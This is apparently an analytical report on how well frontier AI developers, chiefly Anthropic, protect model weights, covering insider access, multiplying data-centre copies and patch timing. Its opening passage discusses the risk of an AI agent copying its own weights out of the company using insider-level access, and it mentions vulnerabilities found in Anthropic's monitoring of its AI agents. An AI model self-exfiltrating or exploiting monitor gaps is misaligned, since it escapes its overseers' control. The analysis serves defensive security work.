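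By this time Anthropic was also relying on the claim to address the risk that a model might copy its own weights out of the company. The February report includes this risk, and a separate assessment of alignment risk lists weight security among Anthropic's "blocking interventions". But the claim's list of attackers describes people and organisations, and it excludes sophisticated insiders. An AI agent working inside Anthropic's systems might have access that would make a human employee a sophisticated insider. Evidence that outside criminals cannot reach the weights is therefore weak support for the argument that a model cannot send them out.

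### August 2026: the same controls under more pressure

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Its information was therefore already a month old at publication. Most of the attention went to other disclosures, including an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, a safeguard separate from model-weight security.

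The weight-security appendix kept the attacker scope. What it added, as the security commentary ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts, was Anthropic's own explanation of why the claim is getting harder to maintain. Three trends work against it:

- New computing capacity comes online at several providers whose security is not equally mature, so there are more places to attack.
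- AI models improve faster than defences do, so motivated attackers become more sophisticated than the defences can reliably stop.
- As Anthropic closes other ways of extracting a model's abilities, for example by verifying customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive.

The first trend concerns the sites and the second the attackers. The third is less obvious. Stopping a rival from training a copy on Claude's answers gives that rival a stronger reason to try to steal the weights. These trends are reasons to expect that the evidence from May 2025 would support the claim less each month, but none of them shows that the claim was false in August.

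The published evidence did not grow to match. The ten controls that ai.rud.is lists from the August report are the same ten as in February. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six, whereas in February it had marked only one such redaction, on the two-person approval rule. Anthropic has good reasons to hide weak points from potential thieves, but a control with a hidden caveat gives an outside reader little support for the claim, since the caveat could be anything from a minor delay to a whole site where the control does not run.

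The model weights had become more valuable. Anthropic judged that its new model Mythos 5 was a significant advance in offensive hacking and restricted it to invited users. It instead gave the public Fable 5, which has the same weights but adds filters that block more requests. Anyone who copied the weights from a server running Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5. Weight security had protected the safeguards on a single product in the case of Opus 4, and now it also protected the limit on who could use Mythos 5.

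Anthropic stated that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect model weights against sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks.

### December 2026: an outside rating

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei added that no incident had prompted it.

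Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was moving more than 100 additional employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many could have exposed the weights. Some of them probably existed when Anthropic published its earlier claims.

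Four days later the Financial Times reported on the security assessments that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (The Free Press Journal, 2026). World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* identifies Rosen as research director at a policy institute and reports her warning that stronger protection would slow the companies down and cost them money.

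The Greek news outlet Proto Thema reported responses from both companies. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which government and industry had to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. An Anthropic spokesperson also pointed to the training delay, the staff the company had moved to security work and tighter limits on the computers used for development, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli report. The same report found no evidence in the Financial Times story that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

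Neither company's response, as these outlets relay them, disputes the rating. The rating is also compatible with Anthropic's own claim, because SL3 is meant to stop insiders too, whereas ASL-3 leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope. A company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall slightly short of SL3 for that reason alone. The rating could equally reflect controls that do not work well, which would count against ASL-3 too. The press accounts do not settle which explanation is right, because they do not specify who the assessors were, when they did the work, or whether they used RAND's 2024 benchmark or its newer list of controls.

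### Has an outsider reviewed the weight-security part?

The public record shows only partial outside review of Anthropic's ASL-3 security. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the controls before May 2025, but Anthropic published neither their names nor their reports. Certification auditors examined the company's security management, and hired testers regularly attack its systems. The weight-security appendix of the February 2026 report names no outside reviewer. For the August report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company, could request an external review but had not done so, as thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

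Outsiders have looked more closely at other parts of Anthropic's safety arguments. METR saw all the redacted text of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which concerned sabotage by AI models. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Neither exercise tested whether a criminal group could steal weights, but they show that Anthropic can give an outsider access to confidential material without publishing it. Confidentiality alone therefore does not explain why nobody has publicly confirmed the six redacted caveats.

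The assessments behind the December report may be the closest thing to an independent judgement of the whole claim, but their value is limited while the assessors are anonymous and their reasoning is private. A developer could address this by letting a named assessor publish a short opinion that states the sites examined, the attackers assumed and the date, without the technical details.

### What other developers publish

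OpenAI's security measures became public partly through the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reports that in mid-2025 the company kept internal systems offline unless staff obtained explicit approval for an internet connection. It also let employees see only the projects they had clearance for, introduced biometric access controls and tightened entry to its data centres. OpenAI described this as part of a broader investment and denied that an incident had prompted it. Anthropic lists similar controls, but the article does not identify a class of attackers that OpenAI's controls should stop. A critic could therefore show that one of them had failed without contradicting anything OpenAI had claimed.

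Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels, with reference to RAND's scale, for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. This makes the intended protection easier to compare between companies than Anthropic's own ASL scale does. A recommended level is a target, so readers still need evidence that a particular model on particular servers meets it.

Anthropic's claim is the easiest of the three to criticise, largely because it specifies who is in scope and who is not. The dispute over cloud staff would have been difficult to have if Anthropic had published only a list of controls. Such detail helps outsiders hold a developer to its claim, but it is not evidence of stronger protection. The December assessments placed Anthropic and OpenAI at about the same level.

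## Staff turnover and the growth of access

Anthropic's security claim excludes sophisticated insiders. Each time the company gives another employee access to the weights, the claim covers theft by one fewer person, even though its wording stays the same. A claim about outside criminals also weakens, because they have one more person to bribe or trick.

### How access builds up

New employees need access to do their jobs, and a manager in a hurry may copy the permissions of someone already on the team. If that colleague has collected permissions over several years, the new employee gets all of them on the first day.

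People who change jobs within the company often keep their old permissions. They ask for new ones immediately because they can't work without them, but nobody complains about having too many. A researcher who moves from training models to product work may also need the old permissions for a few weeks to hand over their previous work. If nobody sets an end date, the researcher may still have them years later.

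When someone leaves, the company closes their main account, but they may also have created a key for an automated script, learned a shared password, or opened an account with a cloud provider that the personnel department doesn't know about. These credentials keep working until somebody finds and revokes them.

Staff who leave also take with them the reasons for security settings. Suppose only the engineer who set the rate limit at one megabit per second knew that the figure came from a calculation of how long a theft would take. Her successor sees a setting that slows everyone down, and raises it. Similarly, if an engineer exempts a backup job from the approval rules for a week and then leaves, her colleagues may keep the exemption for years because they don't know what would break without it. Several people who share such knowledge can also leave together. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats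 X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes a ruling in which a judge noted that eight employees of Elon Musk's company xAI had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

A company can limit this loss by recording a reason, an owner and an end date for every control and exception. If the owner leaves, the exception should end unless a named colleague takes it over.

### Three different counts

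An auditor who asks how many people have access to the weights could get three different numbers:

- the people whom the company has authorised
- the people who could technically reach the weights, with or without authorisation
- the people who actually did so

Many people can reach the weights without being on the list of authorised users. An administrator of the storage system may be able to read every file on it. An engineer who can edit the approval software could approve their own request, and a help-desk employee who can reset passwords could log in as an authorised colleague. Each may have a good reason for their permissions and may never have requested access to the weights.

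The number of people who opened the weights comes from logs, so it is only as accurate as the logging. Logs also record accounts and badges, which someone other than their owner may be using.

### A company that doubles in a year

The following example shows how the first two counts can separate. The numbers are illustrative and rest on these assumptions:

- The company has 1,000 staff on 1 January. It has authorised 50 of them to access the weights, all 50 need it, and nobody else can reach the weights.
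- It hires 1,000 people during the year and authorises 5 percent of them. Nobody leaves.
- Twenty of the original 50 move to jobs that don't need access. Existing colleagues take over their old jobs and get access.
- In 10 percent of these moves, the company updates its list but forgets to remove the person's old permissions.
- In June, the company gives 30 other employees, who run the backup system, administrator rights over the storage that holds the weights.

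| | 1 January | 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Authorised to access the weights | 50 | 100 |
| Kept access from an old job | 0 | 2 |
| Able to reach the weights through the backup system | 0 | 30 |
| Total able to reach the weights | 50 | 132 |

An auditor who checks the list in January finds 50 names, and a year later finds 100. Everyone listed has a good reason for access both times, and the company passes both audits, even though the number of people who could take the weights has risen by 164 percent. Comparing the list with the system's permissions would reveal the two people who kept their old access, but might not reveal the backup staff, whose permissions don't mention weights.

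Old permissions account for very little of the growth in this example. Halving the error rate to 5 percent would remove one person from the total, whereas authorising 2.5 percent of new staff instead of 5 percent would remove 25. A fast-growing company should therefore worry first about how many people it authorises. Old permissions matter more at a company that has stopped growing, because two a year would add up to ten people after five years.

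The example also leaves out employees who leave. A former employee whose password still works adds only one person to the count, but may be a greater risk than a current employee, because no manager sees what they do and they may now work for a competitor.

### What AI staff have taken

The best-documented case is United States v. Linwei Ding. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer. It described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The department's account does not mention model weights.

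A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes.

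Many companies check a leaver's recent activity for signs of copying. A check of Ding's last month of activity would have found no uploads, because he had stopped months earlier. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued much of the material was open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors. The jury rejected this as a defence, but if the claim was accurate, many people could have taken the same files.

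The records of who did what were also unreliable. Prosecutors alleged that an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as though Ding was in the office while he was in China promoting his own company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The amount Ding took is still uncertain, even after a criminal investigation and an 11-day trial. Mint reports more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit reports more than 1,000.

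In xAI v. Xuechen Li, xAI alleges that Li, one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system three days before he resigned in July 2025. According to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025), xAI says he renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. After resigning, Li signed a statement that he had returned company property and deleted any copies. xAI says the statement was false, but an auditor checking whether departing employees had signed the form would have recorded a pass.

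Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order, which requires much less proof than a verdict. Her *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for examination and to list every place he had stored xAI's confidential information. It also barred him from generative-AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that the material was gone. If Li had left a copy off the list, the examiners might never have found it.

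The order refers to "Confidential Information" and does not mention weights. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) describes the accusation as theft of the "entire code base", which may not include weights because developers can store them separately. In a related case against OpenAI, Lin wrote that Li and another former employee had moved xAI's source code onto personal devices, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She was deciding whether xAI's complaint could proceed, and judges assume the alleged facts are true at that stage.

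A case from October 2026 illustrates how staff may be able to enter a room they aren't authorised to use. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in the room. He had no authority to use the room, but according to the FBI a camera later filmed him going in to check the device. The allegations were unproven at the time of the report. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights.

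None of these accounts describes a theft of weights, but this is only weak evidence that weights are safe from employees, because companies can sue only over thefts they notice. The cases do show that some employees have had a motive and a way to take valuable material, and that a company can take months to find out.

### What approval, expiry and reviews catch

Two-person approval works best against someone acting alone. A thief who has taken over one employee's account still needs a colleague's approval, and at Anthropic must also give a reason for the request. The control fails if the colleague approves requests without reading them, or if the requester and the colleague are working together. It also can't stop an employee with a genuine reason for access from misusing that access after it is approved.

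Suppose each person at the example company who can reach the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being willing to steal them. Among the 102 people with direct access at the end of the year, the chance that at least one is willing is about 9.7 percent. If the approval requirement always stops anyone acting alone, a theft needs two willing people, and the chance of having at least two is about 0.5 percent. In January, with 50 people, that chance was about 0.1 percent, so doubling the number of people with access roughly quadruples it.

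The 30 backup staff can bypass the approval system. The chance that at least one of them is willing to steal is about 3 percent, six times the figure for the 102 people who need approval. The company would gain more by closing the route through the backup system than by adding a third approver.

Expiring access removes old permissions without anyone having to remember them. If 100 authorised people each need access for four hours a week, on average only two or three have it at any moment. But all 100 can still request it, and would still count as sophisticated insiders under Anthropic's definition. The right to make a request therefore needs an end date too, or someone who changed jobs two years ago could ask for access and get it. Expiry also doesn't stop an employee from stealing the weights during an approved session.

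In a periodic access review, managers look through a list of permissions and remove those that people no longer need. If permissions become unneeded at random times, a quarterly review that catches every one leaves each in place for about six and a half weeks on average, and an annual review for six months. Both are far too slow to interrupt a theft that takes hours, so reviews help mainly by reducing the number of people who could attempt one.

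Reviews are also easy to do badly. A manager with 300 permissions to check before a deadline may approve them all. A company can test for this by adding ten obviously wrong permissions and counting how many the managers remove. If they miss four, they are probably missing many real errors too. To find people like the backup staff, the reviewer has to start from each copy of the weights and ask who can read it, who can change its permissions, and who can take over the account of anyone who can do either.

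### What a departing expert takes

After a company cancels a departing employee's password, that person still remembers what they learned there. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that the techniques behind a model are often compact enough to leak in a conversation. Experts in their study rated weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible to exploit for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

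The law does not close this gap either. In June 2026, Judge Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI for the second time, holding that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

If a security claim covers only the weights, it stays valid when departing staff take training know-how with them, but their knowledge of how the company protects the weights is a greater threat to it. A former security engineer may remember where the backups are, which exceptions remain open and which alerts nobody reads, and a criminal group could pay for that information. None of the three access controls can remove this knowledge. The company can make some of it useless by moving the backups, closing the exceptions and changing the alerts, but only if it has a record of what the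 engineer knew.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that fewer people know everything. This reduces what any one leaver can reveal, but makes each departure more damaging to the company because fewer colleagues can explain why a control exists. Written explanations in a restricted archive would help with both problems, although the archive would need as much protection as the secrets it describes.

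## New infrastructure and more copies

Every new site where a developer stores or runs its weights has its own administrators, guards and repair staff, so the number of people who could reach the weights can grow even if the developer hires nobody. Each site also holds at least one more copy, and stealing any single copy is enough to obtain the weights.

### Where copies come from

Copies of a model's weights accumulate before training is finished. Engineers regularly save the unfinished weights as checkpoints so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A run that saves one every six hours for 90 days produces 360 checkpoints. The last few dozen may be almost as capable as the finished model, and if a thief steals a checkpoint from before the model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, there is no such safeguard to remove.

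The developer then copies the finished model to inference clusters, the groups of machines that answer customers' requests. Each group of processors running the model needs the weights in its memory. If each copy took up 64 processors, a data centre with 220,000 processors could hold more than 3,400 copies.

Further copies come from selling, adapting and protecting the model:

- Cloud partners need the weights on their machines to offer the model to their own customers.
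- Classified government networks need a separate copy. Anthropic offers versions called Claude Gov in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and in February 2026 it did not monitor how people used them.
- A customer that wants to run the model on its own premises needs a copy on hardware it controls.
- Backups protect the developer against losing a model that cost a fortune to train.
- Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, creates variants. Some are small files of changes that are useless without the original model, while others are complete new sets of weights. Customers of Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, can copy some types of customised model from one region to another, according to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026).

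Other copies remain because somebody forgot about them, such as files left over from training or a researcher's "temporary" copy. RAND gives two examples from outside AI. Attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, that totaled 38 terabytes, the size of 19 copies of a two-terabyte model.

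### How many companies hold one model

As of October 2023, OpenAI distributed its unreleased weights only to Microsoft, according to a company statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

By April 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offered Claude on their clouds. On 10 April, CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, announced an agreement to supply capacity for Claude in phases from later that year, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic turns to SpaceX for Claude capacity*. The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* reports that this capacity is meant for answering customers' requests. In May, Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, and expected to have it within the month.

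Converge Digest lists six outside operators: AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google Cloud, Azure, Fluidstack, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. The announcements give figures for power, processors and money but don't specify which models run where, so up to six outside companies might hold a given model's weights.

Who operates the deployment also varies by cloud. On Bedrock, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per model provider in each region. AWS staff own and operate these accounts, and model providers have no access to them, as AWS's *Data protection* explains. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic itself runs the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. An assessor who examines one arrangement therefore learns little about who can access the weights in the other.

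### The claim boundary

The claim boundary defines which copies, sites and systems a security claim covers. Suppose a developer has model M at four sites, all examined by an assessor, and then opens a fifth. If the claim lists the four sites by name, it stays true, but it no longer supports the argument that nobody can run M without its safeguards, because a thief could steal M from the fifth site. If the claim covers "every site", it now includes one for which the developer has no evidence. In both cases, the controls at the original four sites still work, and an auditor who visits them will find nothing wrong.

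A technical control can enforce the boundary without preventing this problem. For example, Anthropic blocks saving weights outside approved cloud storage. If engineers add a new site's storage to the approved list, the block will allow weights to be saved there, whether or not anyone has assessed the new location.

A published inventory may not show the change either. Anthropic's February report lists the channels customers use to reach each model, such as Bedrock or Anthropic's direct service. The SpaceX capacity was for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, who use the direct service, so an entry reading "direct service" would have been correct both before and after Anthropic started using another company's data centre.

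An accidental omission from a risk report can change its conclusion. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. That omission concerned contractors' use of the models, not stolen weights, but a forgotten data centre could distort a weight-security claim in the same way.

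### The arithmetic of more sites

Suppose each of *N* sites has the same probability *p* of a theft in a given year, and that thefts at different sites are independent. As with repeated attempts on one system, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 0.5 percent, four sites give a total risk of about 2 percent a year, and 20 sites give about 9.5 percent. For small risks, the total is close to *N* × *p*, so doubling the number of sites roughly doubles the risk.

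The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, and a record without thefts would do little to confirm it. A developer with 20 such sites would have a 61 percent chance of going five years without a theft, and could not tell from that record alone whether its sites were this safe or much safer.

*N* should count separately protected sites, not individual copies. The 3,400 copies in one data centre share the same doors, network and administrators, so deleting half of them would barely change the risk. A backup in the same building might count separately if different people manage it under different rules.

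### When sites are not independent

The formula assumes that a break-in at one site has no effect on the others. Shared login systems break this assumption. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. A criminal group got in via one of Okta's suppliers and reached 366 companies through Okta. In the Storm-0558 attack, intruders obtained a cryptographic key, used it to forge login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook, and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations. Sites can also share staff. The same AWS team operates all of Bedrock's deployment accounts, which are in different regions.

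Dependence doesn't always increase the total. If the whole 0.5 percent came from one event that would open every site, the total would be 0.5 percent for any number of sites, because the claim fails whether one copy is lost or 20. The danger is a shared weakness left out of every site's estimate, perhaps because each assessor thought the login system was someone else's responsibility.

The table compares the original estimate with two variations. In the first, one site has a 10 percent yearly risk and the others stay at 0.5 percent. In the second, all sites stay at 0.5 percent, but there is an additional 2 percent chance that somebody steals a credential that gives access to all of them.

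| | 4 sites | 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Every site at 0.5%, independent | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| One site at 10% | 11.3% | 18.2% |
| Shared credential adds 2% | 3.9% | 11.3% |

Four sites, one of them weak, are riskier than 20 good ones. A developer with 20 sites, one of them weak, could close ten of the good sites and reduce its risk from 18.2 to 14.0 percent. Closing only the weak one would reduce it to 9.1 percent. Because of the shared credential, the total can't fall below 2 percent however many sites the developer closes. To get below that, it would have to fix the credential, for example by giving each site separate administrator accounts.

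### Fewer copies, and the pressure for more

RAND advises developers to centralise and limit copies of model weights. Its SL2 benchmark requires a developer either to prevent staff from making copies that break the developer's storage rules or to search the network regularly for such copies. At SL3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed locations. There may be separate copies for training, research and production, but each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The developer also fixes the number of copies in advance.

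Using fewer sites lowers *N*, and it also lowers *p* because they are easier to watch and the developer can spend more on protecting each one. But a central store with several models is a more attractive target, and one break-in could expose them all.

The need for computing capacity is probably the strongest pressure in the other direction. In spring 2026, Anthropic's services were working only about 99.1 percent of the time, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year at that rate (Ji 2026, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). A company in that position has a strong reason to accept computing power wherever it can get it. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon alone covers up to 5 gigawatts, about 16 times the capacity of Colossus 1, and that much would be hard to put in one place.

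Anthropic reports that banks, healthcare providers and governments increasingly need their data processed in their own region, and its agreement with Amazon adds capacity in Asia and Europe. Anthropic chooses countries partly for their legal systems and the security of their supply chains. These sensible criteria concern the country and its suppliers more than the protection of weights inside a particular building.

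Latency, the delay caused by distance, matters less for many uses, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, while a long answer can take many seconds to generate. But the delay adds up for an AI agent that makes hundreds of short requests in sequence, reaching about 30 seconds after 300 requests.

As a compromise, a developer could keep its most dangerous models at a few highly secure sites and run weaker ones more widely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that meet SL5, using data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. They would not suit most commercial customers. Anthropic already varies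 protection by model to some extent, since it did not require ASL-3 protection for its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### What an inventory should record

A developer needs a list of its copies to count its sites or find the weak one. Anthropic's public inventory groups models into categories, which is reasonable for a public document but too coarse for managing copies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, notes that internal versions of Opus 4.6 appear to fall under the same heading as the public version. The essay asks developers to track versions without safeguards, versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, and versions with fewer restrictions for specialists such as cyber defenders. Some of these would be more dangerous than the public model if stolen.

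A usable internal inventory would record the following for each copy, or for each group of identical copies under the same protection:

- the model, the variant, and the version it came from
- whether it is complete, compressed or partial, and which safeguards it lacks
- the building, the company that operates the machines, and any backups made there
- who can read it, who can change those permissions, and who holds the encryption keys
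- why it exists, who approved it, who is responsible for it, and when they must delete it
- when somebody last checked the entry, and how

Compressed and partial copies need their own entries because a thief may not need the whole model. RAND warns that a version storing each weight in four bits can still perform well, and that a quarter of the weights of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

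The developer can look for unapproved copies by comparing the inventory with scans of its storage, records of large data transfers and logs of encryption-key use. Software can identify exact copies by their hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents. But even a slight change to the file produces a different hash, so the developer must also search for files of a suspicious size or format. Scans of the developer's own network will not find copies at a partner's site.

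### How to show that a copy is gone

A developer can delete weights by overwriting them, destroying the drive or destroying the encryption key. RAND's SL2 benchmark already requires encryption for stored weights. Destroying the key makes all the encrypted backups unreadable at once, which is useful when they are scattered across many drives. This works only if nobody has another copy of the key and no unencrypted copy of the weights exists. A machine that has loaded the model may keep the weights in memory until someone clears it.

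It also matters who controls the encryption key. AWS lets customers who customise a model on Bedrock encrypt it with a key they manage, which Bedrock then gets permission to use. A customer who destroys the key can make the stored model unreadable without finding every drive it is on. If the cloud provider controlled the only key, the customer would have to trust the provider to destroy that key.

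Good evidence of deletion would include a record of the key's destruction, a failed attempt to open the file afterwards, and a fresh scan of the site. For a discarded drive, it would include the serial number and a witness to its destruction. RAND cites several companies that disposed of drives without properly destroying the data. The developer should also check its backup schedule, since an engineer who restores last month's backup may bring back the deleted weights.

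All this can show that the developer destroyed the copies it knew about, but not that nobody made another copy first. The inventory should therefore keep each copy's entry after deletion, including when the copy existed and who could access it, in case investigators later need to know where a stolen copy came from.

### Relying on a partner's controls

An inherited control is one that a developer relies on but another organisation operates, such as the guards at a cloud provider's data centre. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, a developer meets the requirement for guarded data centres by using a standard cloud provider. The stricter SL3 benchmark requires a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, machines for the weights that aren't shared with other organisations, and at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between those machines and any public area. A developer that moves from SL2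 to SL3 therefore has to reassess the same building, even if the provider has changed nothing.

How much the developer can verify depends on what it operates. If it runs the model on rented machines, it can check its own software, accounts and logs, but it still depends on the provider for the building, the hardware and the conduct of the provider's administrators. To assess those, it can read the provider's audit reports, if they cover the relevant site and dates, and negotiate a contract that gives it the right to inspect, to test the defences and to hear about changes in advance. Remote attestation can add evidence about the hardware and software on a particular machine, but not about a copy of the model on another machine.

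On Bedrock, the developer can check even less for itself. AWS keeps model providers such as Anthropic out of its deployment accounts and logs, so they can't read customers' prompts and the model's answers, or check which AWS employees have opened their files. AWS could ask an independent auditor to examine the logs and report only on access to the weights, which would protect customers' data and still give the developer some evidence.

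A developer should state in its claim what kind of evidence it has for each site: its own checks, an independent auditor's report, or only the partner's assurance. A single confidence level for "every site" hides these differences. If the developer has only the partner's assurance for a site, it can get better evidence, lower its stated confidence, or remove the weights from that site.

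## Newly found vulnerabilities and stronger attackers

A developer's security claim can become false even if the developer hires nobody, opens no sites and makes no new copies of the weights. A researcher may find a flaw in software the developer has run for years, or criminals may gain the skill to exploit a flaw they couldn't exploit before.

### The life of a flaw

Suppose a developer signs a claim, valid for one year, that it protects its weights against organised cybercrime. At that point, the storage software it uses from a supplier has contained a flaw for two years. The dates below are invented.

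| Date | Event | Is the claim true? | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The developer signs the claim. Criminals lack the skill to find the flaw. | Yes | Its evidence supports the claim |
| 1 April | Better AI tools put the flaw within criminals' reach | No | Nothing new |
| 1 May | A researcher finds the flaw and tells the supplier privately | No | Nothing new |
| 1 July | The supplier publishes the flaw and a patch, or corrected version | No | The claim is false |
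| 4 July | Criminals compare the patched software with the old version and build an attack | No | The claim is false |
| 29 July | The developer patches its last site | Yes, if nobody has copied the weights | The patch is in place, but untested |
| 12 August | The developer finishes testing the patch and searching its logs for a theft | Yes, on the same condition | Its evidence supports the claim again, as far back as the logs go |

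The claim is false for 119 days, but the developer knows this for only the last 28. Managers who track how quickly staff install patches would count only those 28 days.

The change on 1 April is easy to overlook, because nobody has attacked the developer and perhaps nobody has found the flaw. But from then on, the weights are safe from criminals only as long as none of them looks for the flaw in the right place. Leading states could have found it all along, so if the developer had claimed protection against them, the claim would already have been false on 1 January.

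Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who race to exploit newly patched flaws before system owners install the patch.

To restore its evidence, the developer has to install the patch, then confirm that the attack no longer works and that no machine was missing from the list. It also has to look for a past theft. Because it doesn't know when criminals became able to exploit the flaw, it should search back to the day the weights first reached the affected software. If it deletes logs after 30 days, it will have none from April or May.

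### How quickly attackers and defenders move

Anthropic's report covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It gives these times for attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment:

- about three hours to get from one stolen developer token (a credential used by software) to full control of a company's cloud environment
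- "only hours" from first access to bulk data theft at a maker of business software
- about 34 hours to extract more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 corporate customers of another company

These times are not averages, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and could see only attackers who used its models. They are also counted from when the attacker gets in, so they don't measure how soon an attack follows the publication of a flaw. But they show that a developer may have less than a working day to stop a criminal group that is already inside.

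Repairs can take months when they depend on other organisations. In December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* gave websites just over 100 days to replace certificates that depend on one type of cryptographic key. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish replacing vulnerable encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027. Replacing a cryptographic method, as in these cases, is harder than installing an ordinary patch.

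A simple model shows why the two speeds have to be compared. Suppose that after a flaw is public, an attack arrives after *a* days on average and the developer needs *b* days on average to patch. If each happens at random at a constant rate, the chance that the attack comes first is

*b* / (*a* + *b*)

If the attack takes 30 days on average and the patch takes 14, the attacker wins about 32 percent of the time. If AI tools cut the average attack time to three days, the attacker wins about 82 percent of the time. To get back to 32 percent, the developer would have to patch in 1.4 days on average.

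Patching every site takes longer when there are more of them. If ten sites patch independently, with exponentially distributed times averaging 14 days, the last one finishes after about 41 days on average. A developer that can't patch quickly enough can disconnect the affected machines or move the weights off them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives agencies similar advice for encryption, telling them to isolate and monitor systems that "cannot be remediated immediately", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

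### Organised cybercrime is a moving target

Attackers can also improve without anyone finding a new flaw. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a state-sponsored campaign that used a largely automated method. By September 2026, the company had seen that method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and free software provided many of the tools. Criminals had acquired one of the states' methods in about ten months, though they had not caught up in everything.

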